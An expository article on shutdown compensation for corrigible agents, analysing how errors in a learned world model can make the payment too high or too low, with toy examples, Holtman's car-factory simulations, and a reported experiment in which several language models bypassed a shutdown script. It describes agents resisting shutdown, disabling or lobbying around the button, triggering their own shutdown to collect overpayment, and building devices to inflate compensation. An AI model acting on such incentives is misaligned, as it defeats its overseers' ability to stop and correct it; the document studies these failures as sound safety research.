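# How planners can exploit world-model errors to inflate the compensation that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown

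## Shutdown compensation and the estimates it depends on

Shutdown compensation is a proposed method for building an artificial agent that does not resist being shut down. An agent that works for reward usually collects more by running than by stopping, which gives it a reason to keep humans away from the off-switch. The proposal removes that reason by giving the agent, at shutdown, the reward it would have gained by continuing. If the amount is right, the agent expects the same total either way and gains nothing by resisting the switch or by getting someone to press it, a condition researchers call indifference. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in a 2010 technical report, which *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, credits as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. In a system that learns, however, the compensation is an estimate,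 and a system that searches for high reward may find situations where the estimate is too high.

### Agents, world models and planners

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score called a reward. At each step, the environment is in some state, and the agent takes an action and receives a reward. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Together with a starting distribution over states and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, these elements form a Markov decision process. This is the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses it. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the policy's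 value is the total discounted reward it collects, averaged over possible trajectories.

Value can also be calculated from a given point onward, as shutdown compensation requires. For example, a warehouse robot might earn one point for each parcel it delivers before its shift ends. If it can expect to deliver 40 more parcels, the value of carrying on is 40, ignoring discounting.

Outside toy problems, an agent doesn't have the true transition model and must learn an approximation from experience. This learned approximation, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, is its world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive, meaning that it predicts outcomes but doesn't choose actions, and contrasts it with the planner, the part of the agent that searches for the actions whose predicted results score highest. A planner can be paired with different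 world models, and vice versa. Separating the two helps in tracing faults, because an agent can behave badly due to wrong predictions or a wrong objective.

The planner uses the world model to simulate rollouts without acting in the real environment. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how the system encodes its current observation, samples an action from the policy, samples the next state from the learned dynamics, and repeats from that state until it reaches a set horizon. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that a planner chooses between candidate actions by scoring their rollouts with a reward predictor and a value function. In a typical system, the dynamics, the predicted rewards and the value function are all learned, and any of them can be wrong.

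### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its usual form. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set requirements for its utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The agent should shut down when a human presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. It should build successors only if they also obey shutdown commands, and it should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. The last requirement keeps the problem from being trivial, since a machine that does nothing meets the first three.

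The usual reason for expecting difficulty is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, according to the summary of the theoretical literature in *ShutdownMod* (2026). This argument doesn't require the agent to have a survival instinct. Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that words like "knows" and "wants" can be read as shorthand for how an agent acts, and the argument still holds on that reading. He calls an agent shutdown-averse in a situation where it would reliably try to prevent the shutdown button being pressed, and shutdown-seeking where it would reliably try to cause a press. He also proves, under stated conditions, that patient agents will accept early losses to influence a later press. An agent can therefore give up reward to stay on if it is shutdown-averse, or to be shut down if it is shutdown-seeking.

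Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown request. This is a fair point about an agent that invites shutdown because it has noticed a danger, but it is much weaker for one that does so because it gains from being shut down. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent, if it cannot reach the button itself, may do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it. Because compensation rewards shutdown, the ban has to stay for agents that receive it.

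It is less clear how often current systems resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the script in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing them to comply reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but Grok 4 still bypassed the script in 72 percent of runs. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the result. The experiment offered no compensation for shutting down, so it shows how readily models resist but does not test whether compensation would stop them.

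### Why a fixed reward fails

The simplest remedy is to attach a fixed reward to shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that a reward set too low gives the agent a motive to prevent the press, and one set too high gives it a motive to cause the press. Their proof for the low case compares a default action with a manipulative one that costs something but raises the chance of staying on. The agent prefers the manipulation whenever

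δ × (v − c) > p × χ

where c is the fixed payoff at shutdown, v is the value of staying on after the manipulation, δ is the added chance of staying on, p is the chance of staying on under the default action, and χ is what the manipulation costs.

Suppose the warehouse robot can hide a fault from its operator. Hiding it wastes time, which lowers the value of staying on from 40 to 38 points, but it raises the chance of staying on from 0.5 to 0.9. Shutting down tidily, parked in the charging bay, earns 5 points. The left side is then 0.4 × 33, or 13.2, and the right side is 1, so the robot hides the fault. It would do the same for any fixed shutdown payoff below 35.5. Now suppose the robot has a different trick, which also lowers the value of staying on by 2 points but raises the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9. That trick becomes worthwhile once the shutdown payoff exceeds 40.5.

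If the compensation is between 35.5 and 40.5, neither trick leaves the robot better off. A designer who knew the robot's prospects could pick a number in that range. Soares and colleagues note that a roughly correct payoff may be enough when manipulation takes a lot of resources, but that the payoff must be closer to the exact value when manipulation takes fewer. If the tricks in this example took no resources, only a payoff of 40 would work.

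A harder problem is that the correct payoff changes with the robot's prospects, so no fixed payoff will stay correct. A payoff of 40 would be far too small if a second lorry arrived and the robot could expect to deliver 90 parcels, and far too large if a conveyor broke and it could expect to deliver only 10. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown but then wins the lottery, which improves its prospects and gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

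Indifference methods replace the constant with a payment that depends on the agent's circumstances. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the payment combines a bonus that makes up for what the agent would have achieved with the button unpressed and a penalty that takes away what it expects to receive anyway if the button is pressed. Their model has three steps: an action, an observation that reveals whether someone pressed the button, and a second action. The payment in this model depends only on the first action, but an agent that acts many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

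If the robot hides the fault and the operator shuts it down anyway, the compensation raises its total to 38, which is what it would then get by carrying on. If it leaves the fault visible, it gets 40 whether or not the operator presses the button, so hiding the fault now loses it 2 points. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent in their model will not accept any loss to its ordinary goal, however small, merely to change the probability of a press.

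### Armstrong's corrective reward

Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, a short post, states the payment in its barest form. To change an agent from one reward and policy to another without its resisting or causing the change, pay it the difference between the two expected values, each by the agent's own valuation. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, turn this into a definition and prove a theorem about it. Their agent maximises a reward R up to a time t and a different reward R′ afterwards. Just after t it receives a corrective reward, which in its general form is

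C = V∗(R, h) − (1 − ε) V(R′, π_A, h)

Here h is the history of observations and actions up to just after the switch. V∗(R, h) is the expected future reward under R if the agent followed the best possible policy for R from h onward. V(R′, π_A, h) is the expected future reward under R′ if the agent follows π_A, the policy it will in fact use. The basic definition sets ε to zero, and a suggested variant gives it a small positive value. The two terms deliberately use different policies. The first assumes the best possible policy because the switch has ruled out the future it describes, while the second uses the agent's actual policy because it describes the future the agent will have.

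For shutdown, let R be the ordinary reward and R′ the reward for shutting down properly. The first term becomes the continuation value V_c, the expected future reward if nobody shuts the agent down. The second becomes the shutdown value V_s, the expected future reward after shutdown and before any compensation. With ε at zero the compensation is

C = V_c − V_s

The robot's compensation is 40 − 5 = 35 points, which together with the 5 points for parking makes 40. If q is the probability of a press, the robot's expected total is q(V_s + C) + (1 − q)V_c. This equals V_c for every q, so the robot has no motive to influence q. Using the formula this way goes beyond the setting of Armstrong and O'Rourke, where the switch comes at a fixed time. A button press may come at any time, and the agent may be able to affect it. The theorem of Soares and colleagues covers an agent that can affect the press,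 but only in their three-step model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent's policy is optimal for R up to time t and optimal for R′ after t. At any history h just after the switch, the agent can expect V(R′, π_A, h) from its new reward plus the correction V∗(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h). The two terms in R′ cancel, which leaves V∗(R, h), the value of that history to an agent that would go on maximising R for good. Before the switch, the agent therefore values every choice as an ordinary R-maximiser that expects no switch would. Once the agent has received the correction, later actions cannot change it, so only R′ is left to maximise.

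The worked example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door it gives wristbands to people it judges to be adults, losing a point if it asks for identification or if a human, who checks one visitor in a hundred, catches a mistake. Later it works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. A robot that maximises the plain sum gives everybody a wristband, because more wristbands mean more sales. Its expected total is 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it judged visitors honestly at the door. A corrective reward between the two jobs cancels the extra points from the bar. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and at the bar it still serves anyone wearing one.

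### What ε trades away

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this arrangement unstable because the cancellation that makes the switch seamless also means that an agent could delete the corrective reward without gaining or losing expected reward. They fix this by making ε positive. Adding the future reward under R′ to the general formula then gives a total of V∗(R, h) + εV(R′, π_A, h), or V_c + εV_s for shutdown, so the agent has a small stake in how well its shutdown goes.

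The size of that stake matters when the agent builds other machines. Suppose the warehouse robot writes the software for an automatic cart. Adding code that halts the cart on a shutdown signal means losing 0.1 points of ordinary work, but if the cart fails to halt, the shutdown is worth 0 instead of 5. With ε at zero, the robot leaves the code out, since the compensation would rise by 5 to cover the botched shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds no matter how slight the inconvenience or how bad the botched shutdown. With ε at 0.05 and a 50% chance that the button is pressed, a working halt signal is worth 0.5 × 0.05 × 5, or 0.125 points. This is more than the 0.1 points lost, so the robot writes the code.

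The same ε also makes the robot slightly less than indifferent. Shutdown now brings it about 0.25 points more than carrying on does, so it would give up as much as 0.1 points to raise the chance of a press by 0.4. If shutdown had a negative value, the robot would instead give up points to make a press less likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke say only that with a small ε the agent would "likely" still behave as the theorem describes, and this example supports their caution. A larger ε protects the shutdown behaviour better but distorts behaviour before shutdown more. No positive ε gives perfect indifference unless V_s is zero, in which case ε does not protect the shutdown behaviour at all.

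### From true values to estimates

All of this depends on Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumption that the agent knows and uses the true world model, μ. If the agent's own estimate differs from μ, they say, it is important to carry out all the methods using the agent's estimate. They do not explain why, but the likely reason is that the two terms in R′ cancel only if the value the agent expects equals the value the compensation subtracts. Compensation calculated with one model will not generally cancel an expectation calculated with another.

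The remark tells a designer which model to use. It does not say what happens when that model is wrong, and a learned model is always wrong somewhere. A learned agent has no access to V_c or V_s. It has estimates, V̂_c and V̂_s, which it gets from rollouts, from a learned value function or from both, and the compensation it receives is

Ĉ = V̂_c − V̂_s

The compensation error, g = Ĉ − C, is the estimated compensation minus the correct compensation, and it equals the error in V̂_c minus the error in V̂_s. If the robot's model overestimates the value of its remaining deliveries by 12 points and gets the value of parking right, the compensation is 12 points too high, and shutdown is worth more than carrying on. The error can vary from place to place, because the model may be accurate in the aisles the robot visits daily but far off in a loading bay it has seen twice.

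A planner looks for whatever scores highest, so such errors may do more harm than they would if they were scattered at random and the robot met them by chance. Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning call the result model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it as a reversal of ranking, in which one policy scores higher than another in the world model but lower in the real environment. That definition concerns planning in general and does not mention shutdown. Applying it to compensation means combining proofs of indifference for agents that have a true model with research on agents that lack one. The open question is whether a planner can seek out the states where V̂_c is too high or V̂_s too low, and arrange to be shut down there.

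## How an error in the payment becomes a motive to seek or avoid shutdown

When the compensation is wrong, the agent's gain or loss from shutdown is exactly the compensation error, g. Suppose someone shuts the agent down in some state. It collects V_s and the estimated compensation Ĉ, which is V_c − V_s plus g, so V_s cancels:

V_s + Ĉ = V_s + (V_c − V_s) + g = V_c + g

If p is the probability that shutdown comes while the agent is in that state, its expected total there is

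(1 − p) × V_c + p × (V_c + g) = V_c + p × g

This equation follows by substitution from Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition, though they do not state it. It describes an agent that correctly predicts both its rewards and the compensation it will receive, including the error.

When g is zero, the total doesn't depend on p, so the agent is indifferent to shutdown. When g is positive, the total rises with p, so the agent gains from anything that makes shutdown more likely and is shutdown-seeking. When g is negative, the total falls as p rises, so the agent is shutdown-averse. The agent will give up at most p × g of ordinary reward to reach a state where the compensation is too high, because any larger loss would exceed the expected overpayment.

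### Errors in either value

Since g is the error in V̂_c minus the error in V̂_s, overestimating the continuation value inflates the compensation as much as underestimating the shutdown value by the same amount. The warehouse robot, whose true V_c is 40 and true V_s is 5, should receive 35 points at shutdown. The table shows what it receives under different estimates.

| Estimated V_c | Estimated V_s | Compensation paid | Error g | Total at shutdown |
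|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 35 | 0 | 40 |
| 52 | 5 | 47 | 12 | 52 |
| 40 | −7 | 47 | 12 | 52 |
| 52 | 17 | 35 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 17 | 23 | −12 | 28 |

In the second row, the model predicts deliveries that will never come. In the third, it predicts the deliveries correctly but wrongly predicts that the robot will hit a shelf on its way to the charging bay. The robot parks without a collision and keeps the 12 points meant to compensate for one. Checking only the delivery forecast would not reveal this error.

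The fourth row shows equal errors cancelling. The model might wrongly predict that the robot will receive a 12-point bonus at the end of the shift, whether it keeps working or parks. Both estimates are then badly wrong, but the compensation is correct. Indifference depends on the accuracy of the difference between the two values, which a test of either estimate alone does not measure.

### Moving to where the payment is too high

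Errors that vary from state to state give the agent a reason to choose which state it is in when it is shut down. Suppose V_s is zero everywhere and the agent's designers know this, so any error comes from V̂_c. In state A, the true and estimated continuation values are both 10. In state B, the true value is 8 but the estimate is 14, so g is 6.

The agent expects 10 points in A whatever the chance of shutdown, and 8 + 6p in B, where p is the chance of shutdown. It therefore prefers A when p is below 1/3 and B when p is above 1/3. If p is 0.1, B is worth 8.6 and the agent stays in A. If p is 0.5, B is worth 11, so the agent chooses B, giving up 2 points of ordinary prospects for an expected overpayment of 3.

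The agent can gain in this way without touching the shutdown button or influencing anyone who can press it. It goes to the state with the inflated payment and waits. A tamper-proof button would therefore not remove this motive.

An agent that can trigger its own shutdown does better still. If triggering shutdown loses it 1 point, going to B and doing so yields 14 − 1, or 13 points, the highest total of any option. The original value of p doesn't affect this total, because the agent has in effect raised p to 1. Triggering shutdown beats waiting in B whenever (1 − p) × g is greater than the points lost by triggering it. If that loss is small, triggering can make B the best choice even where shutdown would otherwise be too rare to make the trip worthwhile. The agent also does less of what its designers wanted. With a 0.5 chance of shutdown, it would do 5 points' worth of ordinary work on average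 in A and 4 in B, but it does none if it triggers shutdown on arrival in B.

An underestimate gives the agent a motive to avoid shutdown. Suppose state D has a true continuation value of 12 but an estimated value of 6. D is the best state to work in, but it is worth only 12 − 6p to the agent, which prefers A once p exceeds 1/3. If the agent can disable the button and lose only 1 point, it can go to D, disable the button and expect 11. The same error can therefore keep the agent away from useful work or lead it to resist shutdown, depending on how many points it loses by disabling the button.

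All these figures assume that the agent foresees the wrong payment; an agent that shares the faulty estimate would value the states differently.

Even correct compensation can leave an agent with a motive to avoid the shutdown button, because it makes the agent indifferent to being shut down in a given state but doesn't make one state as good as another. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines compensation in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a setting in which a machine learns its reward from a human. One version gives the system the reward it would expect once it has reached the state with the button. This doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to take a route around the button. In the paper's example, the detour is slightly worse, so the system lets itself be shut down, but it would have taken a detour with better prospects. The paper suggests instead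 giving the system the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

### How large an error it takes

A small error may do no harm if manipulation is expensive. Suppose the agent can change the chance of shutdown by δ at a cost of χ in ordinary reward, and that g stays the same whether it does so or not. The change is worth δ × |g| to the agent, so it leaves the button alone as long as

|g| ≤ χ / δ

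Each of the warehouse robot's tricks loses it 2 points and shifts the chance of a press by 0.4. Neither trick benefits the robot unless the compensation is wrong by more than 5 points, so the robot's total at shutdown can safely lie anywhere from 35 to 45. With a fixed payoff, the safe range was 35.5 to 40.5. The range is wider now because the robot loses the 2 points even if the operator shuts it down.

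The 12-point overestimate is well outside the range. By raising the chance of a press by 0.4, the agent then gains 4.8 points and gives up 2. The margin also shrinks toward zero as the agent gives up fewer points to manipulate the button, just as Soares and colleagues found for the fixed payoff. The margin applies only to manipulation of the button. Whether the agent moves from A to B depends on how much ordinary reward it would lose by moving, which may be very little when the two states are almost equally good.

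### Holtman's car factory

*Human Control* (2023), a formal study of shutdown, describes the payment as "carefully tuned". Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses a simulation to show what an agent does when the tuning is wrong. His agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and earns 2 points for each petrol car it builds and 1 point for each electric car. People eventually decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button. After that, the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. The button changes the agent's goal instead of switching the agent off, but the incentive problem is the same, because the agent can compare what it earns before the press with what it will earn afterwards.

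If the agent does not interfere, the press comes at the end of step 6. In each step it chooses one of five actions:

- build 10 petrol cars;
- build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press;
- build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press;
- build 10 electric cars;
- do nothing.

Each act of lobbying before the press thus loses the agent one petrol car, or 2 points. A setting called lobbying power determines how many steps each act moves the press. Holtman discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

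The factory can earn 20 points a step before the button press but only 10 afterwards, so each step of delay is worth about 10 points. At a lobbying power of 0.6, one act of lobbying gains about 6 points from delay, before discounting, and loses 2. The agent lobbies for a later press at every lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried, down to 0.1. At 1.5 and above, it delays the press for the factory's whole life.

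Holtman then kept lobbying power at 0.6 and varied the reward for each electric car built after the press. The table shows the points per step for building 10 such cars.

| Reward per electric car after the press | Points per step after the press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | Lobbies for a later press from the first step |
| 1.0 | 10 | Builds only petrol cars briefly, then lobbies for a later press |
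| 1.5 | 15 | Builds only petrol cars for longer, then lobbies for a later press |
| 2.0 | 20 | Does not lobby |
| 2.5 | 25 | Builds only petrol cars at first, then lobbies for an earlier press |
| 3.0 | 30 | Lobbies for an earlier press from the first step |
| 3.5 | 35 | Lobbies for an earlier press from the first step |

At a reward of 2.0, the factory earns 20 points a step both before and after the press, so the agent has no reason to give up a car to change when the press happens. Rewards below 2.0 act like a negative g, and rewards above 2.0 act like a positive one. When the imbalance is small, the agent waits before it lobbies, probably because it would lose the car immediately, while a distant gain is heavily discounted. Rewards very close to 2.0 should also prevent lobbying, because the gain would be worth less than the car, but Holtman's steps of 0.5 are too coarse to show how close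 they must be.

The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly without learning, because Holtman let it run a copy of the simulator that governs its world. The table therefore shows the effect of a wrong balance, whatever caused it, but not how often a learned model would get the balance wrong.

### Computing the balance at the press

A reward of 2.0 solves the problem in this factory, but the designers would have to build that exact number into the agent before starting it. Arbital explains that this is generally unrealistic because the designers cannot foresee the best policies the agent will find, so they cannot scale the two rewards to be equally attractive. Holtman points out that if people wait to choose the number until they press the button, the agent can lobby them over the choice. He credits Armstrong with the solution, which is to program the agent to calculate the balancing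 reward itself at the moment of the press.

Holtman's version of the calculation has the same form as the compensation V_c − V_s. He tested it at lobbying powers from 0.2 to 5.0, and in every run the agent built petrol cars without lobbying until the press at the end of step 6. He also proves that, just after the press, the agent expects exactly its continuation value. Unlike the theorem of Soares and colleagues, his proof covers any number of steps. It assumes that the agent keeps its reward function intact and that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the agent has.

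Holtman also ran simulations with slightly wrong payments. In one, the agent could build a second assembly line run by another machine. With exact compensation, it was indifferent to whether that machine could be stopped. Holtman then paid only 90 percent of the correct amount, which gave the agent an incentive to influence what happened after the press. The agent now built a line that could be stopped, but it also lobbied a little for a later press, as expected when g is negative. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a positive ε, which is a deliberate error of the same kind, with g equal to εV_s.

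Another run used a formula adapted from Soares and colleagues that calculates both values one step too early, so it includes the cars built just before the press, at 2 points each in the first term and −2 in the second. For 9 petrol cars, this adds an unwanted bonus of 36 points. The press was coming anyway, so the agent had no motive to make it more likely, but it did have a motive to bring it forward and collect the bonus sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting 36 points one step earlier is worth 3.6 points. Moving the press by one step loses the agent 2 points at a lobbying power of 1.0 and 4 points at 0.5. The agent lobbied for an earlier press at 1.0 and above, but not at 0.5 or 0.2.

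Errors in the subtracted term had the same effect. When Holtman let the agent build a device that lowered this term, the agent built it and lobbied for an earlier press of the shutdown button.

When an agent is otherwise indifferent to shutdown, a very small difference in reward can determine whether it tries to cause or prevent shutdown. In a further test with exact compensation, Holtman let the agent press or disable the button itself, and varied how this affected car production in that step. If production fell by 1 percent, a loss of only 0.2 points, the agent left the button alone. If production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and if it rose by 1 percent, the agent pressed or disabled the button.

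Holtman concludes that designers should make it physically difficult to interfere with the button, which in the terms used above means raising χ. In his example, a remote centre keeps sending signed messages that allow the agent to keep pursuing its ordinary goal, and the agent treats their absence as a press of the button. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or attack the centre.

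This protects well against a shutdown-averse agent, which Holtman considers the more dangerous case. It seems less suited to an agent with inflated compensation, which could cause a press by blocking its own receiver. Holtman also suggests a penalty for any object that enters a safety zone around the receiving hardware, but admits that the agent may find loopholes in the designers' definition of the zone. A positive g would give the agent a reason to look for them.

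In Holtman's proof, the compensation is a constant after the button is pressed, whether or not the amount is right. An agent with inflated compensation would therefore obey the button as well as one with the correct amount, and a test that only checks whether the agent stops when the button is pressed would not detect the error. A tester would have to watch what the agent does before the press, including which states it chooses to enter.

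## Whether planning and payment use the same model

A planner has a reason to seek an overpaid shutdown only if it forecasts the overpayment. If its own estimates contain the same mistake as the payment, it sees nothing to gain. Let U_c and U_s be the planner's estimates of the continuation value and the shutdown value, and let F be the payment it forecasts. The overpayment it expects is then

ĝ = F − (U_c − U_s)

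By the same substitution as before, the planner expects a total of U_c + p × ĝ, where p is the chance of shutdown. Its motive depends on ĝ, but the amount it wrongly receives is g. ĝ and g are equal when the planner forecasts everything correctly. This equation and the cases below are inferences from the definition by Armstrong and O'Rourke, who assume that the agent has the true model and so don't need to distinguish ĝ from g.

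The earlier states A and B show how much this distinction matters. Shutdown has a value of zero in both. The payment is based on an estimate of 10 points in A, which is correct, and 14 points in B, where the true value is 8.

### One estimate for both

If the planner uses the same estimate as the payment, it expects 14 points from working in B and 14 from being shut down there, so it values B at 14 whatever p is and will give up nearly 4 points to get there from A. This is ordinary model exploitation without foresight, and the planner would do the same if it had no shutdown button, because it expects to do work in B that doesn't exist.

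Once the agent is in B, ĝ is zero, so the agent expects to gain nothing by making a press more or less likely. If a press comes, the agent collects 6 points too many, but it did not go to B to get them. If the agent instead values a state at 6 when it is worth 12, it stays away from that state, but if it ends up there anyway, it still has no reason to disable the button. An error in the shutdown value gives the agent no motive at all, because it expects to receive V̂_s and expects the payment to subtract the same amount.

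Armstrong's definition uses the same model for planning and payment, since it sets the payment by the agent's own valuation. The example with the slightly worse detour in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows this working despite a gross error. A tenth of the systems have a sign error in their reward function, so they may value a course of action at 54 points when it loses the human 50. The payment matches the faulty valuation, so such a system still accepts shutdown, and the human can stop it before the loss. An error in predicted states, rather than in the reward function, would cancel in the same way.

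When p is 0.1, the agent's ordinary work is still worth less in B, averaging 7.2 points compared with 9 in A. A planner using B's true value would have stayed in A.

### A separate estimator that the planner can predict

Designers might prefer to calculate the payment with a separate estimator, frozen after testing, so that they can audit it and the agent cannot alter it. The planner's world model, however, keeps learning. If it learns that work in B yields 8 points and that shutdown there pays 14, ĝ is 6. The agent can then foresee the overpayment, so it has the motives described earlier, both to move to B and to trigger its own shutdown there.

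Improving the planner's world model can give the agent a motive to trigger shutdown. Suppose the planner's estimate and the frozen estimate that sets the payment both start at 14, so the agent is indifferent to the button. As the agent works in B, the planner's estimate falls to 11 while the frozen estimate stays at 14. The agent now values B at 11 + 3p, where p is the chance of shutdown if the agent doesn't trigger it. If the agent loses 1 point by triggering shutdown, it will still trigger it whenever p is below 2/3, or below 5/6 once the planner's estimate reaches 8. The agent gains more from shutdown as the planner's model corrects its overestimate.

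The LessWrong forum post *example of double indifference* describes an agent that changes how it estimates expected values. The agent forecasts its later compensation with one estimator when the other gives the true amount. The post describes a "tension between accuracy and compensation" and proposes a further corrective reward to remove it. That reward would have to cover the difference between the two estimators, so whoever calculates it needs access to both.

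### A policy trained on the payments

An agent can also learn to favour overpaid shutdowns without forecasting anything. Suppose a learning method runs the agent many times, adds up the reward and compensation from each run, and makes the choices that preceded high totals more likely. With p at 0.5, half the runs in B earn 8 points and half earn 14, for an average of 11, while runs in A average 10. Training therefore moves the policy toward B, although no part of the system represents the 6-point error.

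If the agent happens to press its own button on arrival in B, at a loss of 1 point, it ends up with 13 points. Training then favours the press as well. The policy ends up behaving like a planner with foresight, but only after it has found the profitable behaviour by chance. A rare shutdown may never influence the policy. When p is 0.01, runs in B average only 8.06 points, and training favours A.

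Some learning methods need no payment for certain kinds of interruption. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss Q-learning and Sarsa, two methods that keep an estimate Q of the future reward from each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, so it makes no difference if a human forces the agent to take another. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. To stop a forced action a′ from changing what the agent learns, it needs a correction of

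α × γ × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

where s is the next state, a is the action the agent would have chosen there and γ is the discount factor.

For example, suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the agent estimates the value of its own choice at 14 and of the other action at 5. The correction is then 0.81. If the true value of the agent's own choice is 8, the correction should have been 0.27. However, the same estimates also guide the agent's choices, so the inflated correction only preserves an error the agent already had. For Q-learning, the correction is always zero, so it cannot be inflated. These results apply when the policy changes but the reward does not, so they do not cover a shutdown that replaces the agent's ordinary reward with another.

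### A correct payment and a wrong forecast

A correct payment doesn't guarantee indifference, because the planner may forecast it wrongly. For example, the payment in B may be 8 points, which is what the agent would earn by working there. If the planner predicts the earnings correctly but forecasts a payment of 14, g is zero and ĝ is 6. With p at 0.5, the agent expects 11 points from B and goes there, but it receives 8 whether or not it is shut down. If it gives up a point to trigger shutdown, it expects 13 and gets 7.

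Experience can correct this mistake if the agent, or a successor trained on its records, runs again after the shutdown, because the payment for every shutdown in B is 6 points less than forecast. An underestimate is harder to correct. If the planner forecasts a payment of only 2 points, it has a motive to disable the button, and if it succeeds, it never receives the payment that would have shown the forecast to be wrong.

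The table compares the four arrangements. The correct payment in B is 8.

| Arrangement | Motive | Paid in B | Can experience correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate for planning and payment | Goes to B for work that doesn't exist; indifferent to the button | 14 | Yes, if the agent works in B and earns only 8. A shutdown there pays what the agent forecast, so it reveals nothing |
| Separate estimator that the planner predicts | Goes to B for the overpayment once p exceeds 1/3; may trigger shutdown | 14 | The planner has nothing to correct. Someone must update the estimator |
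| Policy trained on the payments | Learns the same behaviour by trial and error | 14 | Experience strengthens the behaviour unless the estimator also learns |
| Correct payment, wrong forecast | Seeks shutdown if the forecast is too high, avoids it if too low | 8 | Yes if the forecast is too high. If it is too low, the agent may prevent the shutdowns that would correct it |

### What a shared estimate leaves open

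This analysis suggests that a shared estimate is by far the safest choice for the shutdown button, but it does not stop the planner from favoring actions that its model overrates. Holtman warns that an agent with an imperfect world model needs to discount actions whose outcomes it is unsure of. Otherwise it will have an incentive to find and exploit "the prediction noise in the weak parts of its world model".

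An agent acting on a wrong model can also damage its shutdown button by accident. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) lists a failure in which an error in the learned model leads the agent to plan an action that damages a safety mechanism in reality. The robot that drives to the loading bay for imaginary parcels might cut the cable to its button on the way. Indifference doesn't prevent this, because an indifferent agent has no reason to protect the button.

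*Human Control* proves that indifference makes an agent accept shutdown and benefits the user if several other premises hold. The main one is that an agent pursuing its ordinary goal as though no shutdown were coming will keep the human vigilant and able to shut down both the agent and any machines it builds. The agent must also give some probability to every instruction the human might send, and it must lose nothing by being cautious. Even then, the paper calls the guarantee weak. A wrong model makes the main premise less likely to hold, because the agent's plans will lead it to places like B, which it has seldom visited and where its operators may have no camera.

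Using one model for everything may also fail to make ĝ zero. Holtman's compensation subtracts the value of an imagined future in which the agent has only its shutdown reward, while in the actual future it still has its full reward function, including the compensation. In his simulation, the device lowers the subtracted value by detecting which reward function the agent has and sabotaging its work only in the imagined future. What the agent expects to earn therefore does not fall. If the warehouse robot's subtracted value fell from 5 to 0, its payment would rise from 35 to 40, and it would collect 45 with the 5 points for parking.

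Holtman proposes shielding and noise generators around the agent's computer to make such a device impossible. He notes that a less capable agent might exploit a flaw in its physics model to design a detector that works only in that model. The payment would still rise, because the agent calculates it with the same flawed model. This is the closest published discussion of a planner using a model error to inflate its compensation. The motive arises because the two calculations describe different situations, even though they share a model. Holtman's remedy is to change the calculation so that, within it, the agent has the same reward function in both cases.

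### Estimates that change before the payment

The agent decides where to go before it knows what the payment will be. By the time shutdown comes, it may have learned something that changes its estimate. To remain indifferent, it must expect, on average, that its later estimate will equal its present one:

E[later estimate of V_c | what the agent knows now] = present estimate of V_c

An agent that reasons by Bayes' rule can't raise its expected payment by choosing whether to look at new evidence. By the law of iterated expectations, the average of its possible later estimates equals its current estimate. Suppose the agent thinks that B is equally likely to be worth 20 points or 8, so its estimate is 14. On arrival it can take a sensor reading that is correct three times out of four. A good reading will raise the estimate to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 8, or 17, and a bad one will lower it to 11. The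 two readings are equally likely, so the average estimate is still 14, the same as if the agent ignored the sensor.

The agent also can't gain by waiting for a good reading and then triggering shutdown. After a good reading, it receives 17 in compensation if it is shut down, but it also expects 17 from carrying on. All this holds even if B is in fact worth only 8, because the agent's beliefs have to be consistent with one another but not accurate.

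*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* replaces rewards that an agent cannot observe, such as the benefit of a donation to strangers abroad, with the agent's own expectation of them. This leaves expected utility unchanged. Compensation similarly replaces the reward from work that shutdown prevented, which the agent can never observe.

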